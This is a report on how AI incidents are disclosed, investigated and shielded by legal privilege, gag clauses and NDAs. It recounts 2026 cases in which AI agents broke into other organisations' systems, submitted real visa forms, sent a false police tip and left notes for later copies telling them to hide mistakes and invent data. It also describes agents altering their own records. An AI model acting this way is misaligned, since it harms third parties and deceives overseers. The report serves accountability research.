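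Anthropic published its own list of incidents in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice version of a US visa form found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident | When it happened | When the provider noticed | Whom the provider told | Who made it public |
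|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Alert on July 19, connection found on July 20 | Hugging Face, July 20 | Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI its role on July 21 |
| Medicare portal | June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | By August 12 | Services Australia, September 10 | Australia's prime minister, September 24 |
| Gemini | May | Date not given | Date not given | The Wall Street Journal, mid-September |
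| Anthropic, visa forms | May and August | Date not given | US government, date not given | Anthropic, October |
| Anthropic, police tip | July | Late September | Philadelphia police, early October | Anthropic, October |

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI about a day after the alert. Services Australia heard at least 29 days after OpenAI had written up the breach, and 83 days after the breach itself. The chance of discovery may explain the difference. Hugging Face had already gone public, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces, so OpenAI probably could not have hidden its involvement. Nobody in Australia had noticed the breach. This fits the reporting decision described earlier, in which a company that expects exposure prefers to report. But Hugging Face also needed to know quickly which of its passwords and keys the agents had taken, and OpenAI may simply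 have acted more slowly in the Australian case because it was less urgent. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

The Medicare case suggests that some disclosures cluster simply because companies start looking for old failures and find them, not only because one company's admission puts pressure on the others. OpenAI found the June breach when it searched its old records, apparently as part of the wider review that followed the Hugging Face incident.

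Google is a better example of a company whose silence was a sign of trouble. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse. Anyone who in August took that as evidence of better safeguards was wrong, because Gemini had broken into the three companies in May. A reader who suspected an undisclosed lapse would have been right, but one case doesn't show that such suspicion is usually right.

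These incidents all happened during the providers' own training, testing and internal work, not in a customer's ordinary use of an AI product. There was no deployer and no purchase contract to cap liability. The incidents are useful evidence about disclosure, but the clinic could learn very little from them about who would pay for its misfiled letter.

### What METR could and could not examine

Outsiders also saw more of the Hugging Face incident than of any other. OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to study how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged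 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The investigators gained more access as they worked. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection in an early version of its findings, and OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler, broader search. Excluding duplicates, the team had about 1,300 transcripts in total. It could also question OpenAI's researchers, and spoke with nine of them in some depth.

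METR then checked whether anything important was missing. It picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This partly answers Milgrom's worry about proving that a disclosure is complete, since an outsider with a second set of records can at least test the claim. But the test covered one incident over a few days, so it couldn't show whether OpenAI had others.

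The investigators couldn't run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data. The agreement limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. Those are some of the first things an insurer or a regulator would ask about. METR also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

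OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't already public before METR published its report, except for the general scope and terms of METR's work. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says on the front page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This helps because readers of an edited report normally can't tell whether the cuts matter, though they still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

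METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. METR says these concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because it wouldn't depend on companies' invitations.

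The amount of material was also a problem. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team sometimes didn't notice for a while, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries that the original agents had created while experimenting with altering their own records. METR thought these entries were small and easy to spot. Even so, a company's complete files are less reliable as evidence when the system under investigation can write in them.

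METR had asked for more than this in a proposal published on July 28, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse training data. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. For most of them, it presumably had much less access than six days inside a company.

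### What the companies still decide

Voluntary disclosure revealed a lot in 2026. OpenAI published dates that make it look bad, including that of a June 27 alert after which the test continued. It also let outsiders read over a thousand unedited transcripts and reported the weaknesses its agents had found to the maker of the affected software. Newspapers could not have obtained most of this information, and the three large surveys did not name any companies.

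It also depended on incidents that left traces outside the company, and the wiki incident is the clearest example. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that hardly anyone had edited for a decade. The researchers also rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers couldn't have found the posts if the agents had written them on a server inside OpenAI.

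OpenAI released the framework in mid-September. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, OpenAI will publish an incident within six business days if it is "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if it needs a closer look. Complicated cases, particularly those involving other organisations, go through a slower review. OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice before an investigation ends, but it may delay details for legal or security reasons.

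OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. Counting from that date, the rule's six-day deadline would have fallen on August 20 and its 12-day deadline on August 28, both well before Services Australia received its email. But the breach involved another organisation, so it would probably have gone into the slower review, where neither deadline applies, even though such incidents matter most to outsiders.

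There can be a good reason for that, since an organisation with an unrepaired weakness doesn't want the world to hear about it. The Australian documents show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. A better rule might set a short deadline for telling the affected organisation and a longer one for telling the public. The Australian government would have had little reason to object if OpenAI had sent a clear private warning in August.

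The rule also lets OpenAI decide what counts as an incident and when the facts are ready. Deadlines start earlier under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. They run from when the provider becomes aware of a serious incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article accepts OpenAI's point that agents filling an abandoned wiki don't fit any of the code's categories neatly. Fischer and Presta similarly conclude that none of the year's breakouts clearly met the reporting thresholds in US state laws.

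OpenAI published six cases with the framework, and these show what a voluntary rule can add. In one, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in training wrote notes telling later copies to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Nobody outside the company could have seen this. OpenAI also gave a rate for the pattern, saying it appeared in about 2% of the model's internal summaries. It warned, however, that the six cases don't measure how often its models misbehave overall. The company chose which cases to publish, so readers can't tell how many similar ones there were. None of the cases Kanchwala describes is the Medicare breach, about which OpenAI had emailed Services Australia a week earlier.

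Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that wider laws would last longer. A company can drop its own rule when it becomes inconvenient, and competitors need not adopt it. OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, told Axios that OpenAI had acted because the industry has no formal standard, and that the company hopes to help set one. The first real test will be an incident that is embarrassing, expensive and invisible from outside, and the public may never learn whether OpenAI followed its own rule.

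Fear of lawsuits will also affect that choice because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report may reveal when the company found out and what its engineers knew. According to OpenAI's technical report, outside lawyers took part in the response to the Hugging Face incident, assisted by experts including the security firm CrowdStrike.

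## How lawyers and legal privilege shape incident records

Outside lawyers would probably join the investigation of almost any serious AI failure, as they did after the Hugging Face incident. They join because whatever investigators write down may end up in court, so they also have views on what is recorded and who reads it. The best research on this covers cyber incidents, such as data breaches and ransomware attacks. There seems to be no comparable study of AI incidents, so the findings apply to AI only by analogy.

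### What privilege covers

In the US, legal privilege consists of two rules. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to an outside expert whom the lawyer needs in order to give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that a company can lose either attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Showing a privileged communication to an outsider can end the privilege. Work-product protection often survives unless the company shows the material to an opponent, but a court can order its release if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere. A clinic that sends its lawyers' report to an insurer therefore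 risks having to give it to patients' lawyers.

Neither rule protects the facts themselves. Suppose the clinic's lawyers commission a report that finds the triage system misreads faint scans. The patient's lawyers may never see the report, but they can demand the system's logs and question the clinic's technician under oath.

Most incident reports have both a business and a legal purpose, since the company wants to repair its system and defend itself. To decide which purpose mattered more, judges look at who hired the investigator and when, who supervised the work, what the contract required, who paid and who received the report. Courts weigh these factors differently. Many apply attorney-client privilege only if legal advice was the main purpose, while work-product protection usually requires only a moderate emphasis on litigation.

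### The Capital One report

In 2019 the bank Capital One discovered that somebody had stolen data about 100 million of its customers. It already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to investigate such incidents. *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, a June 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, describes what the bank did next.

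The bank hired a law firm on July 20. Four days later the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement for the same services, but under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm in September. Copies later went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant. When customers sued and asked for the report, the bank claimed work-product protection.

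The court first asked whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, and it clearly was. The court then asked whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had to show that the report would have been substantially different, and it failed because the old and new contracts described the same work. The bank had also paid Mandiant partly from its cybersecurity budget and only later relabelled the payments as legal expenses. The report's wide circulation was further evidence that the bank needed it for ordinary business.

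The customers' lawyers received the report under a protective order, so the ruling did not make it public. The court decided only the work-product question and did not rule on attorney-client privilege.

By the same reasoning, if the clinic's contract already requires the provider to investigate faults, having a lawyer sign a second version probably won't protect the findings. The opinion and an earlier article, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022), *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response*, discuss other companies that had more success in protecting their findings.

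| Company | Relationship with the investigator | Did the court protect the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Premera | Mandiant was already reviewing its systems, and only Mandiant's supervisor changed | No |
| Capital One | Mandiant already had a contract for the same work | No |
| Target | One team worked for the business and another for the lawyers | Yes, for the lawyers' team |
| Experian | Mandiant's earlier work was separate | Yes |
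| Marriott | IBM had worked for it for years but signed a new statement of work | Yes |

It isn't obvious why Marriott's new paperwork succeeded when Capital One's failed. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* criticises the Capital One decision for ignoring a more flexible test, which protects a report if preparing for litigation was a key reason for it. Capital One warned that the ruling would push companies to hire unfamiliar investigators after a breach. The judge answered that they could also keep the same firm and have it assign a separate team or do a different task.

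English law is narrower in some respects. It protects a document prepared for litigation only if litigation was its dominant purpose. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), the widow of a man killed in a railway collision asked for the railway's internal accident report. The House of Lords ordered the railway to hand it over, because preventing accidents had been as important a purpose as preparing for a lawsuit. Privilege for legal advice doesn't usually cover communications with outside experts. Since *Three Rivers* (2003), it has covered a company's employees only if they were authorised to deal with its lawyers. An English clinic would struggle to protect an engineer's report that it wanted mainly for repairs.

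### What lawyers tell investigators to leave out

To learn how lawyers respond to this uncertainty, Schwarcz and his colleagues held 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with people who deal with cyber incidents. *Lessons Lost*, a companion study by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), reports interviews with 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from insurance and 5 others. The two papers share authors and quotations, and apparently all 69 interviews, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

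The later interviews included 23 lawyers who advise companies after breaches. All 23 said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer said that about 75% of their cases produced written reports before the Capital One ruling, and at most 25% did afterwards. Another explained that opponents will fight hard to get a report, so it is easier not to have one.

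If lawyers do allow a report, they often edit it. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether the report could call a particular server vulnerable. Many lawyers also keep recommendations out of reports. One gave the example of a report that lists nine improvements when the client makes only three. If one of the other six would have prevented the next breach, the list becomes evidence against the client. Recommendations can also make a report look like ordinary business advice, which weakens the claim to privilege.

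Spoken advice is easy to lose. An investigator might tell the clinic's manager by phone that a person should check every faint scan. If the manager leaves, the next manager may never hear about it. Investigators told the researchers that IT departments use written reports to argue for money from senior management, which they can't do when the advice was given on a call they weren't on.

Lawyers also restricted who took part. Most limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers. In some investigations, the technical staff who knew the systems best joined a call to answer a question and then had to leave.

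People outside the company learned even less. An insurance broker said lawyers showed slides to insurers but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs. One of the largest US cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. One underwriter said the insurer had overhauled its approach to ransomware from the underwriter's own understanding and "not from real data". Regulators' access depended on their power. One regulator had mostly stopped asking whether a report existed, while a state insurance regulator could usually get information because it could threaten a company's licence.

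Existing reports may also be misleading as a group, because several lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the client's security had been good. Suppose lawyers oversee 100 investigations, half at companies with good defences and half at companies with poor ones, and allow 25 reports from the first half and 5 from the second. A researcher who obtained all 30 reports would find good defences in 83% of them, compared with 50% of all the investigations, and might conclude that good defences do little to prevent attacks.

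### How far to trust the interviews

The interviews can't establish how common any of this is. The 5% and 75% figures are individual people's estimates, and the researchers didn't interview companies' own general counsel or track how many people turned down an invitation. Still, they spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two cyber insurers. Four firms held 38% of all such relationships, so a few firms' habits could affect many incidents.

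The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. We can't tell from this figure how many of those investigations ended without a report.

The interviews are also weak evidence about harm. Technical investigators thought missing reports made companies less safe. Most lawyers thought clients were as likely to act on spoken advice as on written advice, though a sizable minority disagreed. Both groups had a professional interest in their answer, and neither study measured whether companies with written reports had fewer later breaches.

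Woods and colleagues tried to check their conclusions in an online workshop, which 61 people watched and 17 commented on. After participants objected, the researchers dropped one of their 12 general statements, that companies often replace investigators midway. But the workshop covered only how insurance works. The lawyers indicated that they wouldn't join one, so the researchers checked the findings about legal advice, which were the most worrying, less openly by emailing the lawyers a written summary.

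### Testing AI systems under privilege

Some lawyers already give AI companies similar advice. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* discusses red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. It recommends that outside lawyers run or direct tests for legal risks, that a separate team handle ordinary performance tests, and that only a few employees see the legal team's results. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke wrote it while they were at the law firm Luminos.Law and President Biden's executive order on AI was in force.

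They also think the safest course is to give regulators and the public nothing from these tests, or as little as possible. Publishing even a summary could lead a court to order the release of the underlying findings. This advice gives companies a legal reason to say less about their safety testing.

When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on privilege for AI red teaming, and they thought protection was likely only if the tests served legal advice. They noted that opponents could still question employees about faults the employees had learned about only from a privileged report.

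The cyber cases suggest that routine AI tests would be hard to protect from disclosure. After its breach, Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, but the court treated them as normal business even though lawyers had supervised them. Monthly accuracy checks on the triage system would probably be just as hard to withhold. A test done only to advise the provider on discrimination law would be easier to protect.

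The advice to run two sets of tests follows Target's example, but none of the breach lawyers interviewed ran two investigations, mainly because of the cost. One said people had misread the Target case, since payment-card rules already required one of its two investigations. Two sets of tests may suit AI developers better than two investigations suit breached companies, because developers can plan tests in advance and don't have to stop an attack at the same time. But if the legal team finds a dangerous fault, it will have to tell the engineers, and each additional person who reads the findings weakens the claim to privilege.

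Employees can also create records that no lawyer controls. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling against a fraud defendant who had prepared documents with the chatbot Claude and then sent them to his lawyers. The judge held that neither protection applied, partly because users' inputs weren't confidential under Claude's privacy policy. A clinic manager who asks a public chatbot to summarise the misfiled letters could create the kind of candid record that the clinic's lawyers hoped to avoid.

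### Failed prompts in Concord v. Anthropic

The most relevant AI ruling comes from *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers had investigators test whether Claude would produce their song lyrics, and Anthropic sought the records of those tests. An earlier order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025), covered a set of 15,000 prompts and outputs. It required the publishers to reveal how many were their own, how many had produced lyrics, and how many had failed or triggered Claude's safeguards.

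In December 2025, according to Cox and Dabdoub, the same judge accepted that the prompts themselves could be work product, because they reveal how a lawyer thinks about questioning an AI system. A May 2025 order in the case, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, discusses a 2024 decision that had already protected lawyers' ChatGPT prompts for the same reason.

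But the publishers wanted witnesses to testify about tests run after the lawsuit began. The judge therefore ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt and output that investigators and client witnesses used in those tests, including the failures. Prompts that lawyers drafted but no testifying witness used stayed protected. She also refused Anthropic's request for all prompts from before the lawsuit. According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026), she reasoned that Anthropic could question the witnesses effectively using the numbers of successes and failures.

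The judge also said that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator," Anthropic could obtain the denominator through discovery. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision magistrate judge allows deposition of Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025) gives the example of an investigator who obtains lyrics from 1% of prompts, which is much weaker evidence than obtaining them from every prompt. Counts of AI incidents without exposure data also lack a denominator.

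The same reasoning could apply to a provider. Suppose it tells a court that its triage system passed 950 tests. That is a 95% pass rate if it ran 1,000 tests, but only 9.5% if it ran 10,000. The patient's lawyers would have a strong argument for seeing the total. But the ruling depended on the publishers' plan to use their tests as evidence, so a provider that doesn't mention its privileged tests may still be able to withhold all of them.

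### Would companies investigate without privilege?

The best argument for privilege is that candid reviews wouldn't happen without it. On this view, the patient loses very little, because the report wouldn't otherwise exist and the patient's lawyers can still get the logs and question the staff. The clinic also learns what went wrong and can fix it before the system misfiles another letter.

Schwarcz and colleagues criticize privilege, but some of their evidence supports the argument for it. Lawyers said that when the Capital One ruling made protection less certain, they responded by asking for fewer written reports, as defenders of privilege would predict.

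Before a breach, the fear of disclosure seems to affect how companies word security audits more than whether they do them. These audits rarely qualify for legal privilege, yet most interviewees thought that companies did them anyway because preventing an attack was worth the legal risk. Lawyers sometimes toned down the results. The fear is probably stronger after a breach, when a lawsuit is a real possibility.

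Companies also give up much of the benefit of a candid review to keep it privileged. If the report contains no recommendations and the IT department can't read it, the company can learn little from it. Schwarcz and colleagues add that most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and they suspect that some law firms emphasise the risk of litigation partly because it keeps them in charge. The need for candour is a good argument for protecting honest reviews, but not for making that protection depend on a lawyer's control.

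### Protecting the investigation while disclosing the facts

Several proposals would protect investigations even when no lawyer is involved, as a US statute already does for some patient-safety reports. The law professor Jeff Kosseff and the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, each proposed a privilege for cybersecurity work in general. Schwarcz and colleagues think these proposals go too far, because protecting routine audits would hide evidence about whether a company had taken reasonable care.

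One proposal would create a legal privilege that begins with a breach. It would cover internal emails as well as outside experts' reports, and a company could share its findings with insurers and regulators without losing protection. Courts might also bar opponents from using later repairs as proof of earlier fault. In return, companies would have to disclose specified facts. A simpler version of this requirement would extend existing federal reporting duties to all severe cyber incidents. A more ambitious version would require an independent or automated system to preserve server logs and other technical evidence for use in lawsuits.

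This could work well in the clinic's case. An engineer could write frankly that the system misreads faint scans and send that warning to the provider, the insurer and other clinics. The patient's lawyers would still get the logs, the software version and the settings, but not the engineer's analysis.

Deciding when the privilege starts would be hard, though. A data breach usually has an identifiable beginning, while the clinic at first knows only that a patient waited too long. If the privilege starts when somebody suspects a fault, the clinic could call every awkward complaint an incident and keep it secret. If it starts only when somebody confirms the fault, the first candid notes have no protection.

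In the Hugging Face incident, an opposing party could obtain staff messages about the June alert if the privilege started with the break-in in July, but those messages might be privileged if OpenAI could date the incident from the first signs in late May. A law for AI would therefore need to include earlier warnings among the facts that companies must disclose.

Preserving logs may not be enough either. Investigators can copy a hacked server's disk, but an AI provider may have replaced the model that made a mistake by the time a patient sues. The provider would have to keep the old version and let an expert run it. Even METR could not run the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

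The patient could end up worse off than under current law. Capital One's customers got a finished analysis from Mandiant, while the patient would get raw data and might need to hire an expert to explain it. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest tools that write reports automatically and describe one for compromised email accounts, but explaining why a model ranked one letter below another is much harder. The proposal still looks better than the present system where companies would otherwise write nothing, but nobody has tested whether it would lead them to write more.

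Woods and colleagues mention two less drastic options. Insurers could ask for written reports on minor incidents that are unlikely to reach court, or governments could pay for independent investigations, as the US does for transport accidents.

### When a court orders disclosure

Courts can order a company to hand over records it would never volunteer, as one did with Capital One. But most cyber incidents don't lead to lawsuits, and many lawsuits end before the parties have to exchange documents. A court also can't order the release of a report that lawyers told investigators not to write.

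Courts in much of continental Europe have traditionally ordered less disclosure than US courts. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will change this for people harmed by defective products, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive is in force, but member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The new rules apply only to products put on the market after that date, so the old rules will still govern claims over older systems.

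Under the directive, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must also protect trade secrets. The company can seek evidence from the claimant too, much as Anthropic did from the publishers.

If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. In effect, the court must be as suspicious of silence as the buyer in Milgrom's model, and more suspicious than the players in Jin and colleagues' experiments often were. The patient would still have to show that the defect caused the harm, although the directive allows other presumptions when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

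The patient could use these rules against the triage system's provider. The directive compensates individuals, not businesses, so the clinic would still have to rely on its contract, with the $200,000 cap, to recover its own $1.5 million.

According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, evidence can include documents that a company has to create by compiling information it already holds. That could help if investigators gave their findings only by phone, but it can't recover an analysis that nobody carried out. National law will largely determine how far lawyers' confidentiality limits disclosure orders. A successful order gives the evidence to the claimant and the court, so researchers will see it only if it comes out in a public hearing or judgment. Many cases will probably settle before then.

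## Gag clauses, non-disclosure agreements and secret settlements

A doctor who notices the misfiled letters can describe them to other clinics unless a contract forbids it. A gag clause is a contract term that stops users or staff from describing a product's faults. Some gag clauses forbid criticism outright, while others have much the same effect by treating ordinary details of the product as confidential.

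The best evidence on gag clauses comes from electronic health record software, which hospitals use to keep patients' notes. Researchers complained about the clauses for years before the US government banned them, and a later study examined whether users had begun to publish more.

### Ten contracts out of eleven

In March 2009 Ross Koppel, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Kreda, a software designer, warned in a medical journal that most contracts for health software stopped hospitals from openly disclosing its faults, even to other hospitals that used the same product. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said the errors that worried them included software that confused kilograms with pounds when working out doses and software that removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. Vendors also relied on a legal doctrine that makes clinicians responsible for catching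 such errors. A hospital could therefore be liable for missing a fault that another hospital had already found but was not allowed to disclose.

Koppel and Kreda's article warned about the clauses but did not count how many contracts contained them. The first study of the clauses came in 2015, when Politico used public-records requests to obtain 11 contracts between hospitals and six of the largest software vendors. Healthcare Dive reports that 10 of the 11 blocked hospitals from revealing problems with the software. The vendors replied that the clauses only protected their intellectual property.

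Politico's sample of eleven contracts was so small that, even if it had been random, the true share with such clauses could have been anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. It also wasn't random, because Politico got the contracts through public-records requests, which private hospitals generally don't have to answer.

Some lawyers thought Politico had exaggerated. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) cites attorneys who had negotiated hundreds of these contracts and had never seen a true ban on disparagement, but it also acknowledges that users get into trouble if their complaints breach the confidentiality or intellectual property terms. David Classen, who had co-written a 2011 Institute of Medicine report on the subject, told Politico that insiders considered those terms the biggest barriers to reporting harm. Both sides seem to have been describing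 the same contracts, and a researcher who searched them only for the word "disparage" could miss the confidentiality and intellectual property terms.

For *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination*, Khairat, Coleman and colleagues (2018) asked people who work with health data whether they could publish screenshots of their software alongside usability research. Screenshots are important evidence because many faults are visual, such as buttons placed too close together. Of 126 respondents, 63% said they had no right to publish screenshots, and 21% said they could do so freely. One hospital's vendor had written down its limits on publication, but the hospital's chief medical informatics officer told the researchers, "I'm not allowed to share the document describing the limitations."

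The survey went to about 3,000 people, and roughly 4% answered. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The 63% also includes some who had no access to the software. Among academics who could use it for research, half said they couldn't publish screenshots. The researchers did not check anyone's contract. About half of the respondents with open-source software, or software their own institution had built, also reported restrictions, which a commercial vendor's gag clause can't easily explain.

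### What the ban covers

Congress ordered a change through the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health software, wrote the detailed rule. When ONC proposed the rule in 2019, WBUR (2019) reported that no official count of gag clauses existed and that the agency was asking the public how common they were.

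The rule has applied to new contracts since June 30, 2020. Under eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, as it stood in August 2026, a developer may not restrict communication about the software's usability, its security, how well it works with other systems, users' experiences, the ways people have used it, or developers' business practices in exchanging health data.

Some reports have complete protection. A doctor can tell a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organisation about an unsafe condition, even if the report contains the developer's confidential information. When doctors write for anyone else, such as the readers of a journal, the developer may still impose five kinds of restriction. If the rule covered the clinic's triage system, they could work like this:

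| What the developer may restrict | What the restriction could hide |
|---|---|
| Statements by its own employees and contractors | An engineer's account of the fault |
| Information about parts of the software that users don't see | The score below which the system marks a letter as routine |
| Use of its intellectual property, but no more than necessary and never "fair use" | Long extracts from the system's code |
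| Altered screenshots, or more screenshots and video than the point requires | A full recording of a day's sorting |
| Knowledge gained only from testing before release | Errors the clinic saw only while trying out an unreleased version |

The exception for parts that users don't see would matter a great deal for AI. Users can see what is wrong with a badly designed dosing screen, but the triage screen shows them only the word "routine." The doctor could publish that result and say it was wrong, but the provider could still forbid the clinic to reveal anything it had learned about how the system produced it.

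The clinic might have no protection, because the ban covers only certified health software. A separate AI tool that the clinic bought to sort letters could easily fall outside it. ONC has since finalised a deregulatory rule, the *HTI-5 Final Rule*, that trims the certification programme that includes the ban.

ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that the agency delayed enforcement until April 5, 2021. A developer could leave a banned clause in an existing contract until the parties next renewed or amended it. Until then, the developer had to notify customers each year that it would not enforce the clause.

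### Screenshots after the ban

In 2023 Meenakshi Bapna, Kristen Miller and Raj Ratwani examined the effect of the ban on gag clauses by counting how many journal articles on the usability and safety of electronic health records contained screenshots. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) reports that the share was 7.6% before the ban and 7.5% after it, while the share of articles that would have benefited from screenshots nearly doubled.

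The ban had no visible effect on this measure. One possible reason is that percentages this low can rest on very few articles. If there were 150 articles in each period (a hypothetical number), 7.6% would be about 11 articles, and the margin of error on the difference between the periods would be about plus or minus 6 percentage points. A study of that size could easily miss a real rise from 7.6% to 12%. With 1,000 articles in each period, the margin would be a little over 2 points.

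Timing is probably a bigger problem. A hospital that signed a ten-year contract in 2018 might still have had the old clause when the study came out. Research also takes a year or more to reach a journal, so some of the later articles probably came from projects that began before ONC enforced anything.

Habit may also keep researchers from sharing evidence. A researcher who has left out screenshots for ten years is unlikely to reread the hospital's contract to see whether the rules have changed. In 2025 the American Medical Association was still trying to debunk the "myth" that vendors could stop doctors from discussing faults, and it wanted hospital leaders, vendors and journal editors to spread the word. Hospitals also have their own reasons for caution. Relias Media's *With or Without Gag Clauses, It Is a Hurdle for ED Defendants* describes a "perverse liability" for users who keep reporting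 errors while continuing to use the system, because the reports could later help show that they knew about the danger.

A later study could separate these explanations by comparing certified software with software the ban doesn't cover. If contracts were the main obstacle, screenshots should become more common for certified products and stay rare for the others. The study could also look beyond journals, because doctors may have sent more reports to patient safety organisations after 2020, and a count of screenshots would miss these.

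A ban on gag clauses in AI contracts would probably not produce much new evidence within three years. The legislature could speed this up by setting a deadline for removing old clauses and by requiring providers to tell both the people who use the software and the managers who signed for it about the change.

### What AI customers can publish

Contracts can also restrict publishing test results. Some database companies forbid customers from publishing performance tests without permission. Programmers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s annoyed Oracle. A similar term in the clinic's contract could stop it from publishing the triage system's error rate.

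Nobody seems to have counted gag clauses across AI products. The broadest survey of AI terms, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), covered 86 widely available tools but focused on copyright, disputes and changes to the terms. It found that 83 of the 86 sets of terms let one party change the contract without the other's agreement, and 47 allowed changes without meaningful notice. A researcher who is free to publish when a test begins could therefore lose that freedom before it ends.

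The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-form contract terms that stop individuals from reviewing a product. It doesn't cover a contract that the clinic and its provider negotiated.

### Employees who know about the risks

The hospital software rule lets developers silence their staff, who often know most about a fault. AI companies have had similar power over their employees. The best-known case became public only because an employee refused to sign an agreement.

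Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise never to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. Vox, which broke the story in May 2024, reported that the agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. After the coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual. Nobody outside the company knows how many former employees had wanted to speak but stayed silent.

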